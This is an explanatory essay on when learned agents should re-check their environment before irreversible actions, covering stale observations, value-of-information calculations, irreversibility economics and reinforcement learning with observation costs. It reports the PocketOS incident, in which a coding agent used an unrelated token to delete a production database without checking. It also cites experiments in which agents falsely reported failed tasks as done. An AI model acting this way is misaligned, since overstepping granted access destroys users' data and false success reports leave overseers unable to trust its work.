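# How learned agents decide when to re-check their environment before irreversible actions

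## What it means to act on an old observation

A learned agent is a system that learned how to choose actions through training, such as a trained robot arm controller or a language model that runs commands on a company's servers. Every such agent acts on what it last observed, and the world can change between the observation and the action. Somebody can often repair the resulting mistake, but the change matters a great deal when the action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects without a loss nearly as large as the original one. Before such an action, the agent can re-check, which means observing again something it has already observed. But re-checking takes time and money, and an agent that re-checked everything before every step would get very little done.

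Suppose an agent is cutting a company's cloud-storage bill by deleting volumes (virtual disks) that no server uses. At 14:00 it lists the volumes and sees in the listing that nothing is attached to volume 7. It works on other parts of the job until 14:20, when it is about to delete volume 7 permanently. The agent has received no new information about the volume since 14:00, but a colleague may have attached a customer database to the volume at 14:12.

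### State, observation and belief

The terms for this situation come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The *state* is the actual condition of the environment, such as whether a server is using volume 7 at 14:20. An *observation* is what the agent receives about the state, in this case the listing from 14:00. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far. When observations do not reveal the whole state, the environment is *partially observable*, and the agent needs a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything the agent has observed.

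Beliefs move for two reasons. As time passes, the agent carries its belief forward through what it knows about how the world changes:

b′(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s before the step, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ while the agent takes action a. When the agent observes o, it multiplies each b′(s′) by the probability of seeing o in s′, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

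Some invented numbers show the effect of the first step alone. Suppose that each minute there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody attaches a given idle volume, and that nobody detaches one. An agent that was certain at 14:00 that volume 7 was idle should put the probability that it is still idle at 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, by 14:20. By 14:00 the next day, the probability should be down to about 24%, even if the agent has received no new evidence that the volume is in use.

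Language-model agents do not normally keep such a table of probabilities. They work in a loop, which *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate web browsers, describes as observing, reasoning, calling a tool and observing again. The surrounding software adds each tool result to the context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, write the context before step t as

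Cₜ = (p, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where p is the prompt, each a is a tool call and each o is the result that came back. Those results are snapshots and not live views. The line reporting no attachments on volume 7 reads at 14:20 exactly as it read at 14:00. A timestamp beside it would help only if the model took account of it.

### Why the textbook agent never has to ask

In the basic textbook setting, an agent never has to decide when to look. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides time into steps. At each step t, the agent receives some representation of the state Sₜ and uses it to select an action Aₜ; a reward and a new state follow. The record of a run is therefore S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, …, with a state before every action. Another textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, explicitly assumes a fully observable environment, in which the agent observes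 the state each time it chooses an action. A storage agent in this setting would automatically receive the current attachments of volume 7 at 14:20, without spending time or effort on a check.

The usual partially observable model still gives the agent an observation after every action, though perhaps a poor one, so partial observability does not by itself make looking a decision. For that, a designer has to add the option of not looking, and normally a penalty for looking. The framework allows both. Sutton and Barto's chapter mentions actions that control where an agent focuses its attention, so looking can be an action like any other.

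The software sends a language-model agent its whole context again at every step, but this doesn't update the observations in it. The information about volume 7 is twenty minutes old and won't be updated until the agent calls the tool that reads volume 7.

### Stale observations and the check-to-action interval

A *stale observation* is one that was correct when the agent made it but no longer matches the world in a way that matters to the action. Liu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains a small web shop. The agent reads a configuration file in which free shipping starts at an order total of 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that it does not qualify for free shipping.

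Their formal definition is broader than the one above. An observation oᵢ is stale at step j if it remains in the context and differs from what a new reading of the same resource would return:

stale(oᵢ, j) ⟺ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

By this test, the 14:00 listing goes stale even if a colleague only renames volume 7. A broad test makes sense for software that keeps a context up to date, because the software cannot predict which details the model will need. An agent that is about to delete something has to take the new database into account, but the new name is irrelevant to its decision.

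Some writers use "stale" to mean only that an observation is old. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) counts an observation as stale once it falls outside a window of recent turns, and states that this does not make it irrelevant. Age alone does not determine whether an observation is still accurate. A reading of a volume can be wrong after two seconds if something has changed the volume, or still correct after a month if nobody has touched it. The agent cannot tell which is the case by studying the reading more closely, because the answer depends on the present state of the volume.

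The *check-to-action interval* is the time between the observation that an action rests on and the moment the action takes effect. In the example, it is twenty minutes plus any delay before the storage system carries out the command. Security researchers call the fault that arises when something changes during this interval *time-of-check to time-of-use*, or TOCTOU. In the classic version, a program checks a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the idea to language-model agents, where the change happens between tool calls. An attacker can cause the change, but so can any other process or a person with no bad intentions, such as the colleague with the database.

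To see how often an observation could go out of date before an agent acts on it, Lilienthal and Hong took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They removed the tasks built for a different kind of attack and those with fewer than two tool calls. In 56 of the remaining 66, one call in the reference solution reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. The researchers identified these potential faults by hand, not from recorded accidents, and most would never cause an accident in an environment where little else changes.

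The intervals can be very short. In the Slack environment, Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.70 seconds between the two calls of a vulnerable pair. *Atomicity for Agents* describes how the problem can occur within a single step of a browser agent, when the page changes after the agent picks a target and the click lands on something with a different meaning. The literature on this is young. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security work, gives the fault its own category and lists two papers in it.

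### Four faults that look like staleness

An agent can delete a volume that is in use even when none of its observations are stale. Distinguishing such errors from those caused by stale observations matters in practice because checking again prevents only some of them.

A noisy observation can be wrong from the start, as when the 14:00 listing misses a server that was using volume 7 all along. In the belief calculation, noise enters through the probability of seeing o in a given state, whereas staleness enters through P, the probability that the state has changed. A second listing at 14:01 can therefore expose a random error even if nothing has changed since. If each listing misses one attachment in ten at random, two independent listings will both miss a given attachment one time in a hundred. But if the listing always leaves out a certain type of server, repeating the call won't help, and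 the agent needs a different tool.

**An assumption never checked.** The agent assumed the volume was unused because it was named "old-test-2", and never read its attachments. Since the agent has no earlier observation of the attachments that could go stale, a rule to refresh old observations will not prompt the first check it needs.

An agent can make a fresh observation and ignore it. At 14:20 the agent reads the volume again and the result lists the customer database, but the agent deletes the volume anyway because that was its plan. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure in the laboratory in *Experience Rot*. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, let agents complete one task, silently changed a detail of the interface and set a second task of the same kind. In one case they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The current tool definition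 in the agent's context listed "guests", but the agent still wrote "attendees". Across six models, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 49% of tasks where the definition showed the change, while agents without the earlier task succeeded in at least 88%. The agents relied partly on old information, since they were copying an earlier call, but fetching the definition again would have returned the same text they already had.

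**The agent's own action may have failed unnoticed.** Suppose volume 7 holds data worth keeping. At 14:10 the agent orders a copy to an archive, the storage system returns "accepted", and no copy appears. The agent then deletes the original. Nobody else has changed anything, and the 14:00 listing is still accurate. The agent wrongly believes that the copy succeeded, and it could have caught the error by reading the archive after writing to it. Xu and colleagues deliberately built services that return the same "accepted" for faulty and correct requests. In 347 of the 348 failed runs where the agent had outdated experience and access to complete documentation, it told the user that the task was done. These results don't show how often real services hide failures this way, but Xu and colleagues cite tests in which four of five production endpoints ignored an undeclared parameter without returning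 an error.

An investigator can usually distinguish these cases by comparing the agent's log of tool calls with the history of the volume. If the log contains no reading of the volume's attachments, the agent acted on an assumption. If a reading disagrees with the volume's history for the same minute, it was noisy. If a reading was right at 14:00 but wrong by 14:20, and the log contains nothing newer, it was stale. The agent's text alone is seldom enough to distinguish the cases, as a real deletion shows.

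### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* as the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a testing system kept separate from the live one, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single delete command, and the volume turned out to hold the live data.

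The fault here appears to differ from the one in the volume 7 case, despite the obvious resemblance. When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. If that is right, the agent acted on an unchecked assumption. It had never found out which environment the volume served, so this was not a case of a harmless volume becoming vital after the agent had looked at it. A rule to renew every observation older than five minutes would not have prompted a check, because the agent had no such observation to renew.

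Crane, like the agent, had made an assumption. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the token had the broadest of four levels of access.

At first, the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old, so reservations and customer sign-ups since then were missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

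The deleted data could be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive told ABC News his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data back. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of recent months, but this may describe the position before the restoration. The agreement between Crane and Railway deserves more weight than Techzine's report because the two had been publicly at odds.

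Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, and according to Abdelwahab the delete command had only made the backups look unavailable in the user interface. Even a fresh check of that screen would have given a wrong observation. The deletion turned out to be reversible, but the agent had no information that guaranteed this. Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard were kept for 48 hours, while the API the agent used deleted them immediately and offered no undo.

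The label "unchecked assumption" rests almost entirely on what the agent wrote afterwards, which is weak evidence. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to treat the details with caution, since the chatbot itself had reported some of them. Crane presents the text as a confession. But a language model's explanation is new output generated in reply to a new question, not a record of the computation that selected the delete command. A model that has its safety rules, the command and an owner's demand for reasons in its context can write a fluent admission of guessing whether or not a guess caused the deletion. The false reports of success that Xu and colleagues describe concern results, not motives, but they show that a model's statements about its own work can be far from the facts.

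A complete log of tool calls would show whether parts of the agent's explanation are true, such as whether it opened Railway's documentation or queried the volume before deleting it. The log could not confirm that the agent "guessed", because that is a claim about its reason for acting. Crane and Abdelwahab both print the delete command, but neither prints the full sequence of calls that led up to it. If one of those calls returned a result naming the volume as production, the agent ignored a fresh observation, which is a different fault from the one it confessed to.

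## Irreversible actions and the value of one more look

At 14:20 the storage agent can delete volume 7 based on the 14:00 listing, re-read the volume's attachments before deciding, or leave the volume alone. The best choice depends on how often people attach things to idle volumes, how much the deletion saves, how much damage it does if somebody needs the volume, and how much time and other resources another reading takes. Under a few simplifying assumptions, these quantities determine exactly when the agent should check again.

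### When a look pays for itself

A *hazard* is a state of the world in which the intended action would cause serious loss, such as a customer database on volume 7. Suppose the hazard was absent at the last look, arrives at a constant rate r per minute, and stays once it has arrived. After t minutes, the probability that it is present is

p = 1 − exp(−rt)

An agent that acts gains G if the way is clear and loses L if the hazard is present. An agent that abstains gets 0. Looking subtracts c from the payoff, always reveals the true state and takes no time.

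An agent that acts without looking expects (1 − p)G − pL. When that figure is negative it does better to abstain, so without a look the best it can expect is the larger of (1 − p)G − pL and 0. An agent that looks first acts only if the way is clear, which has probability 1 − p, so it expects (1 − p)G before paying for the look. The *value of information* is the difference:

V = (1 − p)G − max{0, (1 − p)G − pL} = min{pL, (1 − p)G}

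The agent should look when V is greater than c.

If the agent was going to act, a look is worth pL, because with probability p it prevents the loss. If the agent was going to abstain, a look is worth (1 − p)G, because with probability 1 − p it recovers a gain the agent would have missed. V approaches zero when the agent is nearly certain either way, since the look would almost surely not change its decision. V is largest at p = G/(G + L), where an agent without a look would be indifferent between acting and abstaining. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) uses the same formula to schedule checks of a language-model agent's stored knowledge.

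As an example, suppose G = 10, c = 1 and r = 0.001 per minute, which is almost the same as the rate assumed earlier for volume 7.

| Loss L | A look starts to pay | An agent that cannot look should stop acting | A look stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | after about 1 minute | after about 10 minutes | after about 38 hours |
| 20 | after about 51 minutes | after about 6¾ hours | after about 38 hours |

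Looking becomes worthwhile when the expected loss pL reaches c, the penalty for looking, at t = −ln(1 − c/L)/r. An agent that cannot look should no longer delete once p, the probability of the hazard, reaches G/(G + L), at t = ln(1 + G/L)/r. After ln(G/c)/r minutes, the expected gain (1 − p)G is less than c, so the agent should drop the deletion without looking.

At 14:20 the listing is 20 minutes old and p is about 2%. If deleting a volume in use would lose 1,000, deleting without looking has an expected value of about −10, while looking first has an expected value of about 8.8. If the mistake would lose only 20, deleting without looking has an expected value of about 9.4, and the value of looking first is still 8.8. Whether the listing is recent enough to act on therefore depends on how much a mistake would lose, as well as on the listing's age.

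These numbers are invented, and c = 1 is high, at a tenth of what the agent stands to gain. For a single read-only call, c is normally much lower. At c = 0.01 and L = 1,000, looking again is worthwhile once the last observation is 0.6 seconds old, so when a read is quick and a mistaken deletion would do great damage, the rule comes close to "always look". The decision is harder when looking takes more time or effort, such as when a robot has to stop and turn its camera.

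The weak point is r, because few agents know how often their environment changes. Every time in the table is inversely proportional to r, so if people attach volumes ten times as often as assumed, the one-minute limit falls to six seconds. Somewhat overestimating r mostly leads to unnecessary looks, at 1 each, while underestimating it risks a loss of 1,000. When the loss is large and r is a guess, it therefore seems sensible to guess high.

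### The delay after the look

The rule so far allows no delay between looking and acting. In practice, the model has to process the result and write the next command, and the storage system has to carry it out. Let d be the time this takes, and suppose the command would take just as long without the look. A look can reveal only hazards that arrived before it, so if a colleague attaches the database during the delay, the agent will delete it anyway.

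After a clear look, acting is no longer worth G. It is worth

A = exp(−rd)·G − (1 − exp(−rd))·L

and the value of the look becomes min{pL, (1 − p)A}, or zero if A is negative. Here p is still the probability that a hazard arrived before the look. The term pL does not contain d, because an agent that looks and one that doesn't are equally exposed during the delay. Looking more often therefore does nothing about the risk that remains after the last look. Only a shorter delay, or some way of making the check and the action a single step, reduces that risk.

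Lilienthal and Hong measured 1.70 seconds between calls in their Slack tests. At L = 1,000, that delay would leave a negligible expected loss of about 0.03. With a five-minute delay, A drops from 10 to about 5. With a ten-minute delay, A is slightly below zero, and the agent should not act, however carefully it looked. This can easily happen when an agent checks the volume and then waits ten minutes for a manager's approval, so it should check again after the approval arrives.

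All this assumes that hazards occur independently of the agent's timing. An attacker who can see when the agent checks its environment may wait until afterward to change it, and even 1.70 seconds may be long enough to do that.

### Hazards that go away

Some hazards leave again, as when a colleague attaches a database for an afternoon and then detaches it. Let λ be the rate at which the hazard arrives and μ the rate at which it clears. The probability that it is present then settles towards a long-run value, p∞ = λ/(λ + μ). After Δ minutes without an observation it is

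p(t + Δ) = p∞ + (p(t) − p∞)·exp(−(λ + μ)Δ)

Wu and colleagues use this form. If hazards never clear, then μ is 0 and p∞ is 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose that hazards still arrive at 0.001 per minute, but a database now stays attached for 100 minutes on average, so μ = 0.01. The long-run probability that one is attached is 1/11, or about 9%. At L = 1,000, a look is still worthwhile after about one minute. At L = 20, a look becomes worthwhile after about 73 minutes instead of 51, and an agent that cannot look can keep acting indefinitely, because p never reaches one third, the point at which acting stops being worthwhile. If databases stay attached for just 50 minutes on average, the long-run probability is below 5%, so at L = 20 pL never reaches 1 and a look is never worthwhile, however old the last observation is.

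When hazards can clear, the agent also has a reason to re-check a volume that was in use. If hazards are permanent, an agent that has seen one should never look again. With μ = 0.01, its belief that the hazard is still there falls below 90% after about 11 minutes, after which another look is worthwhile. Wu and colleagues also calculate how long the result of a check remains useful, which is the time until the agent's belief crosses the level at which its best action changes. If the belief settles before reaching that level, time alone never makes the result outdated.

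### Repeated looks through a noisy sensor

The discussion above assumes that a look always gives the right answer, so a second look a moment later would be pointless. When the sensor is noisy, an agent may have good reason to look several times in a row even if the environment hasn't changed.

The standard example is the tiger problem of Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998). An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Listening does not move the tiger. Once the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a random door.

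At the start each door has a 50% chance of hiding the tiger, so opening one is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. It now believes with 85% confidence that the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. That is still worse than paying 1 to listen again. If the next sound also comes from the left, the confidence rises to

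0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 97%

and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. A sound from the other side would have cancelled the first and returned the agent to 50%.

Kaelbling and colleagues find that when an agent has only one decision left, opening a door is better than listening if the agent is more than 90% confident about where the tiger is. With two decisions left, the best policy always listens first, because opening a door would reset the tiger's position and the agent would not know where it was for the last decision. Over a long run, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. If the sensor is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises from two to five.

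In the tiger problem, an old sound is as informative as a new one, and the agent gains by accumulating them. A reading of volume 7, however, becomes less useful as the minutes pass. In many real problems, the agent gains by combining observations, but the older ones are less useful. For example, if the tiger had a 10% chance of switching doors between two sounds, two agreeing sounds would leave the agent about 95% sure where the tiger is instead of 97%, because the first sound would be partly out of date.

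Suppose the storage agent uses the earlier listing that misses one attachment in ten at random, but never shows one that doesn't exist. At 14:20, with L = 1,000, one clear listing cuts the probability of a database from 2% to about 0.2%. A second listing prevents an expected loss of about 1.8, which exceeds its cost of 1. A third would prevent only about 0.2, so the agent should check twice and, if both listings are clear, delete the volume.

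### Degrees of irreversibility

The two rows of the table can describe the same deletion with and without a working backup. The agent stands to lose 20 if somebody can restore the database for that amount, and 1,000 if nobody can. Most real actions fall between these two cases, and several recent schemes for language-model agents try to grade them by how reversible they are.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by their effect on the world outside the agent. Actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a listing, form a separate class. An action is reversible if another action can exactly restore the previous state. It is irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or costs too much. The classes depend on the available tools, so a designer can assign them before the agent starts work.

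*POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky tool calls, uses a finer scale that scores reversibility from 0 to 1. A tool with an exact inverse receives the full weight in its annotation. If another tool can only compensate for the action, the score falls in proportion to what the compensation fails to recover. An action that agents can undo for a limited time keeps its weight until that time runs out, then scores 0. Actions that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system also score 0.

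Railway used the word "delete" for both a dashboard action that could be undone for two days and an API command that its caller could not undo. An agent's information about whether an action can be undone can also become outdated, for example if it remembers a backup that has since expired.

The re-check rule can take account of this. Let ρ be the probability that recovery works, including the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time, and let u be the cost of recovery. The loss to put into the rule is

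ρu + (1 − ρ)L

With u = 20 and L = 1,000, a backup that always works limits the loss to 20, and another look becomes worthwhile after 51 minutes. If the backup fails one time in twenty, the expected loss is 69 and a look becomes worthwhile after about 15 minutes. Even a small doubt about whether the backup will work removes most of its benefit. PocketOS's founder was in roughly this position until Railway recovered his data.

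### Why irreversibility favours waiting

A large L is one reason to be careful with irreversible actions. Another is that an irreversible action removes the chance to use information that arrives later. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, developed this argument separately in work on the environment and public investment.

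Suppose the storage agent has found volume 9, full of old survey data, and has asked its owner whether anybody needs it. The owner will answer tomorrow. There is a 5% chance that somebody needs the data, and deleting it would then cost 100. If nobody needs it, deleting the volume saves 10 today or 9 tomorrow, after another day's rent. Deleting today is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Deleting tomorrow regardless of the answer is worth 3.55, so an agent that ignores the coming answer will delete today. But an agent that waits, and deletes only if the owner says nobody needs the data, can expect 0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

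The argument rests on several premises, and the example shows what each contributes.

- **Uncertainty.** The agent does not know today whether anybody needs the data. If it did, the owner's answer would add nothing.
- **One-sided irreversibility.** Deleting the volume today settles the matter for tomorrow, while keeping it leaves both options open. With a free undo the agent should delete today and restore the data if the owner objects, which is worth 9.5.
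- **Learning.** The answer arrives before tomorrow's decision. Without it, waiting only costs a day's rent.
- **A simple choice.** The agent either deletes the volume or keeps it. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state the original result for all-or-nothing choices of this kind and for benefits that rise in a straight line with the amount invested.

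The calculation uses plain expected values, so the result doesn't depend on the agent disliking risk. Waiting isn't always the better choice, however. If deleting today saved 15, it would be worth 9.25, and the agent should go ahead.

Economists call the extra value of waiting *quasi-option value*. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis describes it as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. In the example it is 8.55 − 3.55 = 5, the amount by which the answer improves the result for an agent that has kept the data. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, similarly defines it as the value of learning conditional on preservation. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, points out that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Without the answer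 the agent would have deleted the data today for 4.5, so the answer improves its overall result by only 8.55 − 4.5 = 4.05.

The re-check formula also gives 5, the smaller of 0.05 × 100 and 0.95 × 9. Waiting for the owner is in effect a look that costs a day's rent. But an agent that simply waits on volume 7 has no prospect of new information, so it gains nothing while its last observation gets older.

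### Where the argument fails

The result is less clear-cut when the agent can commit partially. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) asked how a decision should change when the decision-maker expects better information before the next one. He counts information as better if everyone who uses it would be at least as well off as with the alternative.

Epstein's proof for all-or-nothing choices is short. Better information cannot change the value of an irreversible commitment, because there is nothing left to decide afterward. It can raise the value of waiting but cannot lower it. So if waiting is the best choice with poor information, it is still the best choice with better information.

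The effect also survives some partial commitments. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn farmland into highways but not back again. The better the information the planner expects, the less land the planner should pave now. But the improvement in information matters only if some of the possible news would lead the planner to pave more and some would make the planner wish for some of the farmland back. If all the news that the improvement helps the planner tell apart would prompt the same one of these reactions, or neither, it makes no difference to today's decision.

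Epstein's general test uses J(x, ξ), the best result the decision-maker can expect from tomorrow onwards, given today's choice x and tomorrow's probabilities ξ. If the marginal value of x, ∂J/∂x, is convex in ξ, better information never lowers the best x. If it is concave, better information never raises it. If it is neither, the direction of the effect depends on the particular probabilities.

His savings example shows how the effect can fail. A person divides their wealth between three periods and will learn something about the return on savings before the second decision. Money spent today is gone, so they have a reason to save more and use the information later. Better information also makes the future more comfortable, which is a reason to spend more now. With constant relative risk aversion α, better information makes them save more if α is below 1, less if α is above 1, and the same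 amount if α is exactly 1. A firm that must order machines before it knows its selling price can likewise order more or fewer as its information improves, depending on how easily labour can replace the machines.

Economists have since disagreed about how common such failures are. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose consumption may cause damage later, and found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only under a fairly restrictive condition on attitudes to risk. Narain and colleagues reply that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) also finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but confirms that it fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. *Option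 Value and Flexibility* gives a necessary and sufficient condition, and shows that the direction of the effect remains ambiguous for most kinds of model.

This dispute matters little for an agent about to delete a volume, because the choice is all-or-nothing. It could matter for an agent that spends a fixed budget in stages, which resembles the savings problem. I suspect the premises themselves will be the problem more often.

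Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a discount expires or a leak keeps spreading. In such cases, both acting and waiting rule out some future choices. In other cases, the agent can learn only by acting, so waiting gives it no new information.

### Learning which actions are irreversible

Both the re-check rule and the argument for waiting require the agent to know whether an action is reversible. A designer can record this for a few familiar tools, but a trained agent may encounter actions that nobody has classified. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to estimate reversibility from experience. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably lies between them.

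"There Is No Turning Back" (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the original state afterwards. A limited version counts only returns within K steps. Calculating this probability directly is hard, so the method instead trains a neural network on an easier task, predicting which of two shuffled observations came first. Both observations come from nearby points in the agent's recorded runs. A prediction near 50% suggests that the agent moves freely between the two states, while one near 100% suggests that it moves in only one direction.

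Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least half the true probability of return under the agent's current policy. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that the agent has at most a 10% chance of getting back if it keeps following that policy. Another policy might do better. For example, an agent that always opens a door and never closes it produces the same records as one whose door cannot close.

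Some randomness in the agent's behaviour helps with this, but the formal guarantee is weak when an action takes many steps to reverse. If the policy gives every action a probability of at least ρ, an action that the agent can reverse in K steps must score at least ρᴷ/2. One push in the puzzle game Sokoban takes 17 moves to reverse, so with ρ = 0.05 its guaranteed score is below 10⁻²², far too small to be useful. The estimates still matched the truth closely in the Sokoban tests, so the method works better there than the theorem guarantees.

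An agent can use the estimate to penalize actions that seem hard to reverse, or to filter them out. In a simulated garden where stepping on grass spoils it permanently, an agent with the filter learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, though it learned more slowly. The filter had learned from runs of a random policy. Such runs are harmless in a simulation but would be unacceptable on a production database, where random actions could permanently delete data.

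Later work addressed some of these weaknesses. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a reversibility classifier to recognise when a learning agent is already in an irreversible state. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) replace the ordering task with a direct count. After each action, the program checks whether the agent returns to its earlier state within K steps, then updates a running average for that action in that state. They also add a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected.

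Sorstkins and colleagues report over 99.8% fewer falls in a small grid world with a cliff. In their own tests, the rollback was the critical component, which limits how far the result applies to irreversible actions. A simulator can put an agent back on the cliff edge after a bad step, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a database cannot undo the deletion.

A language-model agent can also draw on what its model learned in training about what commands do. As a baseline, *POLAR* includes a prompt that gives a model a tool's name and arguments and asks for one word, "reversible" or "irreversible". General knowledge may be enough to recognise a delete command, but the name and arguments alone don't show whether last night's backup succeeded or whether a 48-hour recovery window is still open, so the agent has to check.

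## Agents that learn when to pay for an observation

The re-check rule needs numbers for how often hazards arrive, how much damage they do and how large the penalty is for looking. An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts without these numbers. To teach it when to look, researchers subtract a penalty from its reward for each observation, and it learns by trial and error which observations are worth the penalty.

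### Putting a price on looking

At each step the agent chooses a pair (a, m). The control action a changes the environment, and m is 1 if the agent also wants to observe the resulting state, or 0 if it doesn't. Each observation costs c. The agent learns to maximise the *costed return*,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − c·mₜ) ]

where R is the ordinary reward and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The observation comes after the action, so a storage agent that wants to re-read volume 7 before deleting it has to choose "wait and observe" first, then delete on the next step.

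Researchers disagree about whether an agent that skips an observation should still see its reward. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, give the agent its reward at every step. *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) assumes that the agent collects the reward but cannot see it. This matters because a reward can reveal the state. An agent that receives −1,000 after deleting a volume knows that the volume was in use, even if it didn't check. A real storage system may send no such signal, so the agent can finish its job without learning that anything went wrong.

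### Mixing open-loop and closed-loop control

The idea dates from the early 1990s. *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty* (Hansen and Cohen, 1993) describes an agent that chooses an action together with the number of steps to wait before looking again. In its example, a process deteriorates through stages 0 to 4, and the agent knows the probabilities of moving between stages. In stage 4, the process loses 2 per step until the agent restarts it. A restart costs 3 and each look costs 1. The best policy is to wait 11 steps after seeing stage 0, 8 after stage 1, 5 after stage 2 and 2 after stage 3. Starting from stage 0, this policy has an expected discounted cost of 4.98, compared with 21.06 for looking at every step. The planner in Hansen's *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* (1994) also sets the interval between looks according to the state and the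 cost of looking.

In 1996, Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein showed in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* how an agent could learn such a policy without knowing the probabilities. Their agent mixes closed-loop control, which means observing after every action, with open-loop control, which means carrying out a sequence of actions without observing. It learns using Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the entry part of the way towards the reward it received plus the highest value in the table for the next state.

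An agent that acts without looking doesn't know which state it is in, so Hansen and colleagues add "memory states" to the table, each consisting of the last observed state and the actions taken since. If the sensor is perfect, the agent needs no other history. But the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

Their solution is to stop exploring a sequence of actions when even a free observation at its end would not make it worthwhile. Suppose the agent last saw state x and has since taken actions a₁ to aₖ. Let g be the expected reward from those actions and h the discounted value of then observing the state for free. If g + h is no greater than V(x), the best return the agent already expects from x, it does not need to explore longer sequences that begin with those actions.

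Hansen and colleagues tested this on a robot crossing a 20-cell grid. The robot receives 100 points for stopping at the goal and loses 4 for each move and 1 for each look. Its moves go as intended 80% of the time. There are over 64,000 memory states with at most five moves between looks, and over 16 million with at most nine. With the pruning rule, Q-learning had to explore fewer than 1,000 states. They also proved that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every unpruned state and reduces its learning rate suitably.

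### Replacing a look with an estimate

Bellinger and colleagues returned to the problem in 2020 with Active Measure RL, and believed their method to be the first solution. The Q-learning version, AMRL-Q, keeps one table of values for the pairs (a, m) and another that counts how often each action has led from one state to another. A step works as follows:

1. The agent picks the pair with the highest value, or occasionally a random pair.
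2. If the pair includes a look, the agent pays c, observes the new state and adds the transition to its counts.
3. If it does not, the agent draws a state from the frequencies it has recorded and continues as though it were in that state.
4. The agent updates the value of the pair, using the reward minus any payment for looking.

Pairs that include a look start with a small positive value, typically 0.1, and the others start at zero. The agent therefore looks often at first and less often as its counts improve.

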